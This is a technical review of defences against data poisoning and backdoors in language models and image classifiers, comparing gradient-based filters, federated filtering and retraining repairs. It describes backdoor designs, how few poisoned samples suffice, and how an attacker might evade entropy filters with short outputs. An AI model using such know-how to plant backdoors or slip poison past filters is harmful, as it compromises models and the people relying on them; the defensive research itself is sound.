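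In a second, more convincing experiment, Li poisoned 1% of a set of maths problems so that a 1.3-billion-parameter model would answer "James Bond always wins." Six of the ten top-ranked examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. After Li removed those 100 and retrained the model, the phrase no longer appeared. Li says the method needs no prior knowledge of the attack, but the sentiment experiment used the 100 test inputs with the highest concentration of trigger words.

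In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) studied poisoned summaries, such as those that reverse an article's sentiment or change a fact. They used DataInf to measure each training pair's influence on 1,000 clean documents and kept the top 20%, which contained 87–89% of the poisoned pairs. This took less than an hour on one A6000 graphics card for models with 400 million parameters. If 10% of the data is poisoned, more than half of the selected pairs are clean. They therefore narrowed the selection with further checks for sentiment, toxicity, factual errors and bias, and overall precision was 85–92%.

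These attacks have no trigger and affect ordinary documents, so clean documents can reveal the poisoned pairs' influence. They would reveal much less about a backdoor that stays inactive on clean text. The content checks also require the defender to guess what kind of damage the attacker wants. Filters such as *GradSentry* (2026) score each sample by its own gradient, so they need neither a triggered prompt nor clean documents for comparison.

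All these methods score each sample separately, but a backdoor can depend on how samples combine. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor on its own, yet plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. From the clean examples, the model learned to link the attacker's output to the trigger rather than to the task or format. TracIn takes its gradients from a training run on the full mixture, so it doesn't score the poisoned examples in isolation. But it still adds up individual contributions, and that sum can't show that the backdoor needed both groups.

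## Filtering poisoned fine-tuning data for language models

People who fine-tune language models on outside data want to find poisoned samples before they pay for the training run. Several filters published since 2024 try to do this using parameter gradients computed on the model before fine-tuning. That model has not learned the backdoor, so the filters cannot be relying on neurons that detect the trigger to separate poisoned samples from clean ones.

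### Clustering output-layer gradients

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) introduced GraCeFul in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*. The method computes each training sample's gradient for the output layer only. This layer is a matrix W that turns the model's last hidden state, a list of d numbers, into a score for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, v is 32,000 and d is 4,096, so each gradient g is a table of 131 million entries. The defender then takes five steps.

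1. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the table as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
2. Keep the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, or 1/64 of the entries.
3. Reduce these to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the samples vary most.
4. Split the samples into two clusters by cosine similarity.
5. Discard the smaller cluster.

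The transform is

ĝ = C_v g C_dᵀ

where row k and column j of the n×n matrix C_n hold √(2/n) · cos((2j + 1)kπ / 2n), with √(1/n) in place of √(2/n) when k = 0.

Wu and colleagues chose this transform because earlier studies found that language models learn a backdoor faster than the clean task and that the backdoor tends towards low frequencies. In those studies, frequency describes how a model's output varies with its input, whereas in GraCeFul it describes how the gradient varies from one row or column of the table to the next. The order of the columns is also arbitrary, because renumbering the hidden dimensions throughout the network would leave its behaviour unchanged.

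The transform cannot separate the samples by itself. C_v and C_d are orthogonal matrices, which preserve every dot product, so the cosine similarity between two gradients is the same before and after step 1. Only the truncation in step 2 can change it. Wu and colleagues varied the layer and the clustering algorithm but report no run without the transform, so the gradients alone may account for the separation.

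CUBE, another filtering method, trains the model on the suspect data for one pass and then clusters hidden states. It caught every poisoned sample on Llama-2-7B but also discarded many clean ones, about 2,000 of 4,500 in one case. GraCeFul missed a few poisoned samples but flagged almost no clean ones. GraCeFul took 40 minutes and CUBE took 114.

### One entropy score per sample

*GradSentry* (2026) starts from the same output-layer gradient but never compares one sample with another. It keeps the first eighth of the rows and of the columns, without a transform, and computes the 16 largest singular values σ₁, …, σ₁₆ of what remains. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares that add up to 1:

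pⱼ = σⱼ / Σₗ σₗ

The score is the normalised spectral entropy of these shares:

H = −(Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ) / ln 16

H is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread equally across all 16. With four equal singular values and twelve zeros, H is ln 4 / ln 16 = 0.5. The method flags samples with high scores.

To set the cutoff, the method smooths the scores of the whole dataset into a density curve and finds the peaks nearest 0 and 1. The cutoff is the score where the curve is lowest between those peaks, or 0.7 if there is no clear pair of peaks. The other samples therefore affect the cutoff but not a given sample's score.

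Unlike Chan and Ong's test, GradSentry neither requires nor detects a shared gradient direction, since two poisoned samples can have perpendicular gradients and the same high entropy. It needs to store only one number per sample, while GraCeFul stores about two million per sample until it reduces the dimension. At four bytes per number, that takes about 41 gigabytes for 5,000 samples.

### Detection on four question-answering sets

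*GradSentry* compares the two filters on Llama-2-7B, with 10% of the data poisoned. Each of the four datasets has 3,401 to 5,000 training samples, all questions with short answers. The triggers are rare tokens, a fixed sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, and a rewrite of the text in biblical style.

F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where R is the sensitivity, called recall in these papers, and P is the precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. The ranges below cover the four attacks, and the last column comes from separate runs on unpoisoned data.

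| Dataset | Filter | Sensitivity | F1 | Unpoisoned data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | GraCeFul | 88.5–89.7% | 93.9–94.6% | 52.5% |
| WebQA | GradSentry | 100% | 69.7–73.4% | 89.4% |
| FreebaseQA | GraCeFul | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |
| FreebaseQA | GradSentry | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | GraCeFul | 99.0–100% | 99.5–100% | 77.6% |
| CoQA | GradSentry | 100% | 99.6–99.7% | 99.9% |
| NQ | GraCeFul | 98.4–99.6% | 99.2–99.8% | 91.7% |
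| NQ | GradSentry | 100% | 97.4–97.7% | 99.4% |

GradSentry's F1 on WebQA was about 70% because it flagged 246 to 295 of the 3,061 clean samples along with all 340 poisoned ones. Losing 8–10% of the clean data is tolerable when the filter catches all the poison.

The runs on unpoisoned data matter more for an owner who has no particular reason to suspect an attack. In these runs, GradSentry kept 97.17% of the data on average and GraCeFul kept 79.37%. GraCeFul always forms two clusters and discards the smaller one, so on clean data it removes whatever natural group the clustering finds, which on WebQA was nearly half the dataset.

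GradSentry's sensitivity stayed at 100% at every poison ratio from 1% to 90%. Its average F1 was 82.4% for ratios up to 5% and 98.8% for ratios above 50%, but much of that difference arises because F1 depends on the proportion of poisoned samples. If the filter flags 9% of clean WebQA samples, at a 1% poison ratio it flags about 300 clean samples and 34 poisoned ones, and F1 is only 18% even though it catches every poisoned sample. GraCeFul's average F1 fell to 50% or less once most of the data was poisoned, because it treats the smaller cluster as poisoned and that cluster then holds the clean samples.

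### Gradients from a model without the backdoor

Both filters run before fine-tuning begins. The results in *GradSentry* confirm this, since its sensitivity and F1 are identical to two decimal places whether the owner later trains all the weights or only small added matrices (LoRA). This is expected if the scores come from the same untouched model in both cases.

That model has never seen the trigger paired with the attacker's output, so it has no poison neurons that stay silent on clean data, and the mechanism Chan and Ong describe cannot operate. The low-loss penalty does not apply either, because before training the attacker's text is unexpected and can produce large errors.

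*GradSentry* proposes that a clean sample reinforces directions the model already uses, while a poisoned sample must both preserve the normal task and encode a link from trigger to output, which spreads its gradient over more directions. But a sample's gradient at the starting weights reflects only the model's current prediction errors on that text. It does not identify the trigger, because a single sample cannot show that the odd words and the odd output are linked.

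The signal more likely comes from the output than from the trigger. Every attack in these comparisons keeps the correct answer and appends the same text, an invitation to click on a malicious address "for more information". Within each dataset, GradSentry's F1 hardly changes whether the trigger is a few rare tokens or a complete change of style, which suggests that the trigger contributes little.

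For GraCeFul, a repeated output is enough to create a cluster. The output-layer gradient of one sample is

G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

where the sum runs over the T tokens that the loss covers. Here pₜ is the list of predicted probabilities, eₜ has a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and hₜ is the hidden state. Poisoned samples have the same tokens at the end of the answer, so their errors fall in the same rows of G, and the hidden states there should be similar too. Their gradients then share a direction, much like μ but caused by the output.

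A defender may be able to find such a cluster without gradients. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues represent each response by its word counts, giving more weight to words that are rare in the dataset. Poisoned responses formed compact clusters because the malicious outputs were consistent, while clean responses were scattered.

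### How answer length limits the entropy

Length could explain GradSentry's scores, but repetition cannot, because the method never compares samples. The following argument is inferred from the published formulas and figures and does not appear in *GradSentry*.

Each term in the sum for G is the product of one column and one row, which is a matrix of rank 1. A sum of T such terms has rank at most T, and so has any block cut from it. It therefore has at most T nonzero singular values, and their entropy is highest when they are all equal. If T is 16 or less,

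H ≤ ln T / ln 16

| Tokens covered by the loss | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.90 |
| 16 or more | 1 |

Wu and colleagues report that clean answers in these datasets average 4.8 to 5.6 tokens. The appended text probably adds about a dozen. If the loss covers only the answer, a typical clean sample cannot score above roughly 0.6, whatever its content, while a poisoned one can reach 1. An answer of six tokens or fewer cannot reach the default cutoff of 0.7.

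The argument depends on which tokens the loss covers. Neither Wu and colleagues nor *GradSentry* specifies this, and *GradSentry* defines T only as the sequence length. If the loss also covered the prompt, T would be far above 16 for every sample and the limit would never apply.

The best cutoffs suggest that only the answer's tokens count toward the scores. Including the prompt, an average input has 84 tokens in FreebaseQA and 467 in CoQA. If all of them counted, a dozen extra tokens would matter much less in CoQA, and the scores should separate poisoned from clean examples less well there. Yet the cutoffs that would have given the highest F1 were almost the same, at 0.755–0.758 for FreebaseQA and 0.756–0.759 for CoQA. The two datasets have answers of similar length.

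*GradSentry*'s comparison of layers also supports this. In the last layer of a language model, the query, attention-output and feed-forward matrices affect only the prediction at their own position. If the loss covers only the answer, their gradients also have at most T terms. The key and value matrices carry information from the prompt to the answer, so their gradients include terms from the prompt and can exceed T terms. In earlier layers, the gradients of all the matrices include terms from the prompt for the same reason.

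| Matrices in Llama-2-7B | Positions in the gradient, if the loss covers only the answer | F1 at the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Answer | 99.9% |
| Last layer: query, attention output | Answer | 98.9–99.1% |
| Last layer: feed-forward | Answer | 99.6–99.9% |
| Last layer: value | Prompt and answer | 93.2% |
| Last layer: key | Prompt and answer | 83.7% |
| Middle layer: all seven | Prompt and answer | 33.9–95.4% |

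*GradSentry* explains its results by closeness to the output, where an attack has its effect. That fits the general trend but doesn't explain the gap between the query and key matrices, which are in the same layer. The length argument predicts this gap, although other properties of attention could also contribute.

A similar limit may explain why the small LoRA matrices gave an F1 of at most 66.6%, even at the best cutoff. These matrices have rank 4, so their gradients have at most four nonzero singular values and no sample can score much above 0.5.

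Response length could also explain the false alarms on WebQA. Its training prompt asks for all the correct answers in a list, so a question with many answers would have a long clean response. FreebaseQA uses the same prompt, but its trivia questions probably have a single answer more often. Checking whether the flagged clean samples were the longest would test this explanation.

None of the reported experiments controls for length. *GradSentry* tests an attacker who knows the method, adds ordinary sentences to the prompt, and keeps only the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious text. Sensitivity remained at 100%, but the malicious text was as long as before, so both explanations predict this result. *GradSentry* leaves open whether an attacker could choose poisoned samples specifically to lower their entropy.

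It would be more informative to test an attack with a short output, such as a trigger that makes the model replace a five-token answer with a false one of the same length. If the loss covers only the answer, such a sample cannot score above 0.58, so the filter would miss it at the default cutoff. The filter is likely to make the opposite error, flagging clean samples, in datasets of essays or computer code, where clean responses run to hundreds of tokens and their length no longer keeps their scores below the cutoff. The simplest control would be to append a harmless sentence of equal length to some clean answers and see whether the filter flags them. Ranking the samples by answer length would also be a useful baseline, since it might work nearly as well in these four datasets.

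### When many owners hold the data

Clustering also needs enough samples, which can be a problem in federated learning, where several organisations (clients) train a shared model without showing each other their data. Each client trains locally and sends only weight updates to a server.

In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) split each of the same four datasets among 25 clients, so each client had 136 to 200 samples, with 10% poisoned. When each client ran GraCeFul independently on its own WebQA samples, average sensitivity was between 68% and 83%, and F1 was below 49%. On FreebaseQA, GraCeFul still found every poisoned sample, so it does not always fail on small datasets.

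Their own method lets clients pool what they learn without sharing text. Each client clusters its gradients and sends the server the average gradient of its largest cluster. The server clusters these averages and returns the mean of the main cluster. Each client adds that mean to its gradients as an extra point, clusters again and keeps the samples whose gradients fall in the same cluster as that point. A client whose data is mostly poisoned can still recognise its clean samples if enough other clients have mostly clean data.

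Sensitivity was 100% in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and 92.0% and 99.4% in the other two. In a harder test, two attackers with different triggers and outputs poisoned 70% of the data at 60% of the clients. Clients working alone detected 11% of the poisoned data, and using the shared average raised this to 99%.

GraCeFul always discards a cluster. Zhao and colleagues also address this problem by having the client treat all its data as clean if the silhouette score shows that the samples do not divide clearly. With unpoisoned data, their method lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset.

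The method takes its gradients from a LoRA matrix in the last layer, before the first round of training. LoRA adds the product BA to a frozen weight matrix, and B starts at zero. Zhao and colleagues found that gradients of B worked very well, but gradients of A gave a sensitivity of 37% and an F1 of 14%. Flagging 37% of the samples at random would give an F1 of about 16%, so the gradients of A evidently held no information. Zhao and colleagues attribute this failure to A's random starting values. A simpler explanation is that, by the chain rule, the gradient of A is Bᵀ times the gradient of the full matrix, which is exactly zero for every sample while B is zero.

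*ProtegoFed* keeps the cosine transform but drops the truncation. It then arranges the samples by the distances between them. Because the cosine transform is orthogonal, it doesn't change these distances, so it should not affect the result. In the main tests, every poisoned answer again ends with the same malicious text.

### Scoring the tokens of one input

Gradients can reflect a learned trigger if the defender computes them on a model that already has the backdoor. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) does this for BERT-family text classifiers, which read a whole text at once and assign it a label. Its method, X-GRAAD, compares the tokens within one text to find any that dominate the prediction. It checks inputs while the classifier is in use, so it does not filter training data.

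For each token k, the method computes two quantities. The attention Aₖ is the total weight that all the tokens in the text place on token k, averaged over the model's attention heads. The gradient size Dₖ is the length of the derivative of the predicted class's score with respect to the token's embedding. With Ā and D̄ as the averages over the text, the token's score is

sₖ = (Aₖ − Ā) · Dₖ / D̄

A text's score is the highest score among its tokens. Each token distributes a total attention weight of 1, so the average attention received, Ā, is always 1. A trigger that receives 3 units of attention and has a gradient four times the average gets a score of (3 − 1) × 4 = 8, while a token with 1.2 units and a gradient 0.8 times the average gets (1.2 − 1) × 0.8 = 0.16.

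For BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT, the defender sets the cutoff at the 95th percentile of clean texts' scores. When a text scores above the cutoff, the method inserts or replaces one or two characters in its most suspicious tokens and classifies the altered text. After this change, a trigger such as "cf" no longer matches what the model learned, while misspelling an ordinary word usually does little harm.

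Das and colleagues tested three attacks on two sets of film reviews and one of news articles. The attack success rate fell to 0% in all nine BERT experiments and to at most 9% with DistilBERT. ALBERT, another compact model, was harder to protect, and the defender had to lower the cutoff to the 65th percentile, which sends about a third of clean texts through the alteration step. In the worst case, 20% of attacks still succeeded and clean accuracy was 81.5%, about 11 points lower than with two of the other defences. In a separate comparison on news articles, combining attention and gradients gave a lower attack success rate than using either alone.

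X-GRAAD depends on a short trigger concentrated in a few tokens, as Das and colleagues assume. A trigger such as a biblical style or a particular input length has no single token for the method to find. The attention part of the method would also need adjusting for generative models such as Llama, in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Early tokens can receive attention from more positions than later ones, so they would tend to score higher whether or not they were part of a trigger.

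## Retraining once the poisoned samples are flagged

When a filter runs before training, the owner can drop the flagged samples and train on the rest. Chan and Ong's test runs after training because it needs a network that has already learned the backdoor. They use the flagged samples to repair that network by training it for one more pass over an altered dataset.

### Adding the extracted signal to clean images

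The repair starts from the flagged images, the target class and the base class, and has five steps.

1. For each class y other than the target class, compute the input gradients of the flagged images as if their label were y.
2. Scale these gradients to length 1 and extract their first singular vector, v_y.
3. Add 500·v_y to every training image in class y, cut off any values outside the pixel range, and keep the label y.
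4. Change the label of the flagged images to the base class.
5. Train the backdoored network for one pass over the result.

In the Ship-to-Frog attack, step 3 alters 44,500 images in nine classes and leaves the frog images unchanged. Chan and Ong extract the signal again because the flagged samples alone show the trigger more clearly than the whole target class does. They use the label y in step 1 to avoid copying real frog features into the other classes.

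The added signal activates the poison neurons, which get almost no gradient from clean images. In the three-neuron classifier, raising x₁ from 0 to 6 on an average base-class input moves the score from −0.3 to +0.3, so the classifier no longer predicts the base class. The label is still the base class, so training lowers the poison neuron's outgoing weight. For the same downstream error, that weight's gradient is about 8,000 times its average on clean data.

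The added signal must be strong enough to pass the neuron's cutoff. If it raised x₁ only to 2, the neuron would stay off and nothing would change. This may be why the multiplier is as large as 500. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a signal spread evenly over all 3,072 entries changes each by about 9, and a signal concentrated in one pixel pushes it to the limit of its range.

A singular vector's sign is arbitrary, and the algorithm listing has no step for choosing it. The wrong sign would subtract the trigger and push the poison neuron further below its cutoff. A defender can choose the sign that gives the flagged gradients a positive average projection, because strengthening the trigger raises the loss for every label except the target.

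### Accuracy on triggered images after the repair

Each row below covers the same nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with poison ratios measured within the base class.

| Network and trigger | Poison ratio | Accuracy on triggered images before | After | Largest loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, overlay | 10% | 1.2–16.6% | 87.8–97.6% | 1.0 points |
| ResNet-18, one pixel | 10% | 0.4–3.0% | 81.4–98.2% | 0.7 |
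| ResNet-18, overlay | 5% | 5.0–49.0% | 80.0–96.3% | 0.8 |
| ResNet-18, one pixel | 5% | 0.3–8.2% | 87.9–97.7% | 0.4 |
| VGG19, overlay | 10% | 4.5–48.9% | 74.5–96.1% | 1.4 |
| VGG19, one pixel | 10% | 0.2–6.5% | 73.5–97.6% | 0.6 |

The repair worked in all 54 experiments, though less completely on VGG19. The weakest VGG19 result was 73.5%, for cars with a one-pixel trigger and Cat as the target class.

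Low accuracy on triggered images after the repair does not always mean that the backdoor survived. For ResNet-18 and the one-pixel trigger on cats with target class Horse, the repaired network classified 81.4% of the triggered cats correctly and only 6.1% as horses. The other errors, about two thirds of the total, put the cats in other classes.

Chan and Ong compare their repair with Tran and colleagues' spectral-signature filter for one-pixel triggers at the 10% ratio. The average attack success rate over the nine pairs was 2.5% after the repair and 2.0% after the filter. The repair did better on six pairs, worse on two and the same on one. The results are close, but the filter needs an estimate of the number of poisoned samples and a full retraining, while the repair needs neither. Most of the remaining attack "successes" for both methods involve cats and dogs, which a network may confuse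 without any trigger.

The experiments always combine the added signal with the relabelling, so we can't tell how much each contributes. For example, with the one-pixel trigger on Bird and Airplane, the filter missed 78 of the 500 poisoned airplanes, enough to sustain a one-pixel backdoor by Hayase and colleagues' estimate, yet attack success after the repair was only 0.4%. Relabelling alone could explain this, since 422 images with the trigger are now labelled Airplane and only 78 are labelled Bird. The added signal could also explain it, since it puts something like the trigger on tens of thousands of images in nine classes.

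The repair may also teach the network to treat the trigger as evidence against Frog, because the trigger appears in every class except Frog during the extra pass. Chan and Ong's experiments would not have detected this side effect, since they report accuracy only on triggered ships and on clean images. Ruling it out would require a test on triggered frogs.

The same imbalance might explain some of the lost clean accuracy, because the network sees no unaltered images from the other nine classes in its final pass. Chan and Ong instead suspect that the altered images push the network towards more robust features, which reduces accuracy somewhat, as happens in adversarial training.

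### Deleting, relabelling or unlearning

The obvious alternative is to delete the flagged samples and train a new network. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren et al., 2021) compared this with several other uses of flagged images. Poisoning 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with the BadNets patch gave an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 85.4%.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) flags images by loss instead of gradient direction. Networks usually learn a trigger within a few passes through the data, so poisoned images soon have the lowest losses. To widen the gap, ABL reverses the training step for any image whose loss falls below 0.5. This holds the clean images near that value, while the poisoned ones still drop below it. After 20 passes, the 500 images with the lowest losses were all poisoned, compared with only 26% without the reversal.

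The table shows what happened when the defender flagged 20% of the dataset, or only 1%.

| Treatment of the flagged images | Attack success, 20% flagged | Clean accuracy | Attack success, 1% flagged | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, retrain from scratch | 11.2% | 86.0% | 100% | 85.2% |
| Delete, fine-tune all layers | 99.1% | 83.6% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Relabel using a new network trained on the rest | 21.3% | 84.4% | 100% | 83.9% |
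| Shuffle their labels | 30.2% | 83.8% | 99.98% | 82.8% |
| Unlearn by gradient ascent (ABL) | 3.0% | 86.1% | 3.0% | 86.1% |

ABL's figures are the same in both comparisons and match its standard run with 1% flagged, so the 20% entry is probably not a separate test.

Deletion fails at 1% because the 4,500 poisoned images that remain are more than enough to implant the backdoor in a new network. Relabelling also fails, since each image counts equally in training and the 4,500 wrong labels outnumber the 500 corrected ones. In Chan and Ong's experiments, corrected labels outnumbered wrong ones because their filter caught most of the poisoned samples.

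Gradient ascent escapes this arithmetic. ABL trains the network to lower

L = (mean loss on unflagged images) − (mean loss on flagged images)

The minus sign makes the network worse at giving triggered images the target label. Each mean has a total weight of 1, however many images it covers. The 4,500 missed images make up about 9% of the unflagged set, so their weight is 0.09, against 1 for the 500 flagged images. If both groups have similar parameter gradients, the push to forget the trigger is about 11 times as strong as the push to keep it. Li and colleagues don't give this calculation, but it follows from their loss. The second term has no lower limit, which is a reason to use it sparingly. They apply it only for the last 20 passes, at a learning rate of 0.0001.

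Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced average attack success from 97.7% to 7.7%, and average clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.6% to 84.8%. Attack success stayed higher for overlays (16.2%) and for a composite trigger that mixes existing features (29.8%). Li and colleagues suspect that overlays are harder to isolate because clean images can contain similar patterns. When half the dataset carried the patch, flagging 1% still reduced attack success to 5.0%, but clean accuracy was only 70.5%.

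Another of their experiments bears on the comparison missing from Chan and Ong's work. The defender had a backdoored network and 500 clean images, but no poisoned samples. A separate method, Neural Cleanse, reconstructed a trigger from the network, and ABL's ascent step then used that trigger. The patch's attack success fell from 100% to 0.12%, with almost no loss of accuracy, and the overlay's fell to 1.2%. A reconstructed trigger can therefore be enough to repair a network without relabelling any real poisoned images, at least with this training objective.

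### Gradient-guided repair with clean images

An owner who receives a trained network may have no training data to filter. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam et al.) assumes access to only the network and a small clean set, about 5% of the training data. Its method, PGBD, also uses the target class, which it infers with Neural Cleanse.

For each class c, PGBD computes a prototype P_c, a central point among the activations of the clean images in a late layer. The direction from class c towards the target class t is V_c = P_t − P_c. PGBD then fine-tunes the network on the clean set to lower

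L = L₀ + λ · cos(∇L_p, V_c)

where L₀ is the ordinary classification loss, λ is 10, and L_p is the distance between the image's activations f(x) and its own class's prototype. With respect to those activations, the gradient of L_p points along f(x) − P_c. The added term is therefore the cosine between the image's displacement from its class centre and the direction of the target class. It is 1 for an image displaced straight towards the target and −1 for one displaced straight away from it.

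This term relies on triggered images moving towards the target class along roughly the line that joins the two prototypes. Amula and colleagues found that the two directions align well in the last group of convolutional layers, so changing how the network uses that direction can affect triggered images even though none are in the clean set. Unlike the added signal in Chan and Ong's repair, the term does this without activating a silent neuron.

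| Dataset and trigger | Attack success before | After plain fine-tuning | After PGBD | Clean accuracy before | After PGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets patch | 88.9% | 8.4% | 0.8% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan patch | 100% | 99.9% | 6.8% | 93.0% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10, overlay | 92.9% | 92.4% | 4.9% | 93.1% | 86.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets patch | 94.9% | 89.1% | 18.4% | 57.1% | 48.5% |
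| Tiny ImageNet, Trojan patch | 98.6% | 97.4% | 21.1% | 56.9% | 41.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, overlay | 95.6% | 89.1% | 14.1% | 57.0% | 42.0% |
| Faces, sunglasses | 86.2% | 74.5% | 5.0% | 93.3% | 71.7% |
| Faces, masks | 99.7% | 21.1% | 3.3% | 69.2% | 63.5% |

PGBD removes most of these backdoors but can lower accuracy a lot. Across the six attacks on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by an average of 4.4 points, and for faces with sunglasses it fell by nearly 22. Chan and Ong's repair never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 points, though their attacks had a single base class and they had the full training set. If the owner has the original data, finding the poisoned samples seems worth the effort.

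### How many missed samples matter

*GradSentry* reports a comparison in which removing most of the poisoned samples was enough to stop backdoor attacks on a language model. On the WebQA question-answering set, the GraCeFul filter missed between 35 and 39 of the 340 poisoned samples, about 11%. After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the remaining data, the success rate was 0% for all four attacks, compared with between 50% and 99% without a filter.

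Souly and colleagues found a reason not to rely on percentages like this one. They pretrained 72 language models from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

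The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. For a given number of poisoned samples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on attack success.

The two results are compatible, since GraCeFul left fewer than 40 poisoned samples. They suggest judging a filter by how many poisoned samples it leaves behind. If an attacker adds N samples and the filter has sensitivity s, then N(1 − s) remain. To get 250 documents past a filter, the attacker needs 2,500 at 90% sensitivity and 25,000 at 99%, which is still only 0.016% of the training text of the 13-billion-parameter model. A better filter forces the attacker to add more samples, but a sensitivity that protects a dataset of 3,400 questions may not protect a web-scale one.

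No single number of missed poisoned samples is safe for every attack. Li and colleagues report that some strong image triggers still succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. The samples a filter misses may also differ from the ones it catches. A poisoned answer whose gradient looks ordinary might contribute less to the backdoor, which would make GraCeFul's misses less dangerous than 37 poisoned samples chosen at random. Fine-tuning on random subsets of 35 to 40 poisoned samples would test this.

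Later training can also reduce the damage from missed samples. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors planted in pretraining did not survive supervised post-training. They caution that the models they tested were small, and that other researchers found backdoors more persistent in larger models.

### The cost of flagging clean samples

Deleting some clean data usually does little harm to average accuracy. Li and colleagues flagged 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, at least 5,000 of which must have been clean, and the network they retrained without the flagged images was slightly more accurate than the backdoored one. In the *GradSentry* comparison, CUBE discarded nearly half of the clean CoQA samples, and the resulting model scored 70.9%, compared with 74.9% with either gradient filter.

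Smaller differences in that comparison are hard to interpret. For one attack on FreebaseQA, the detection scores imply that the training sets left by GraCeFul and GradSentry differed by a single clean sample, but the models trained on them had accuracies of 54.6% and 62.4%. Something other than the filtering must have caused most of that gap.

The other repairs do more than remove flagged samples, so flagging a clean sample by mistake can do more harm. Chan and Ong's method gives such a sample the wrong label. In the one-pixel experiment on Bird and Airplane, it wrongly flagged about 160 birds and relabelled them as airplanes. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, but that is an average over ten classes, and accuracy on birds could have fallen more.

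Gradient ascent trains the network to misclassify flagged samples. Flagging more images lowers attack success further but also lowers clean accuracy, so Li and colleagues recommend flagging less than 5% of them. Their method, ABL, always flags some samples, even when none are poisoned. On three unpoisoned image datasets, it reduced accuracy by 0.7, 1.5 and 1.6 percentage points.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how filtering affects rare samples. Gradient filters flag examples that differ from the rest of their class, and an uncommon bird species or an unusually long answer can differ without being poisoned. If 50 of 5,000 bird photographs show one species and the filter removes them all, the class loses only 1% of its images, but the network gets no training on that species. None of these comparisons reports accuracy on such subgroups.

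A person can check a few hundred flagged images one by one before the owner deletes or relabels them. This is much harder for pretraining data. The training text for Souly and colleagues' largest model would make about 155 million documents of the same average length as their poisoned ones. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of them, reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million clean documents to find 250 poisoned ones.
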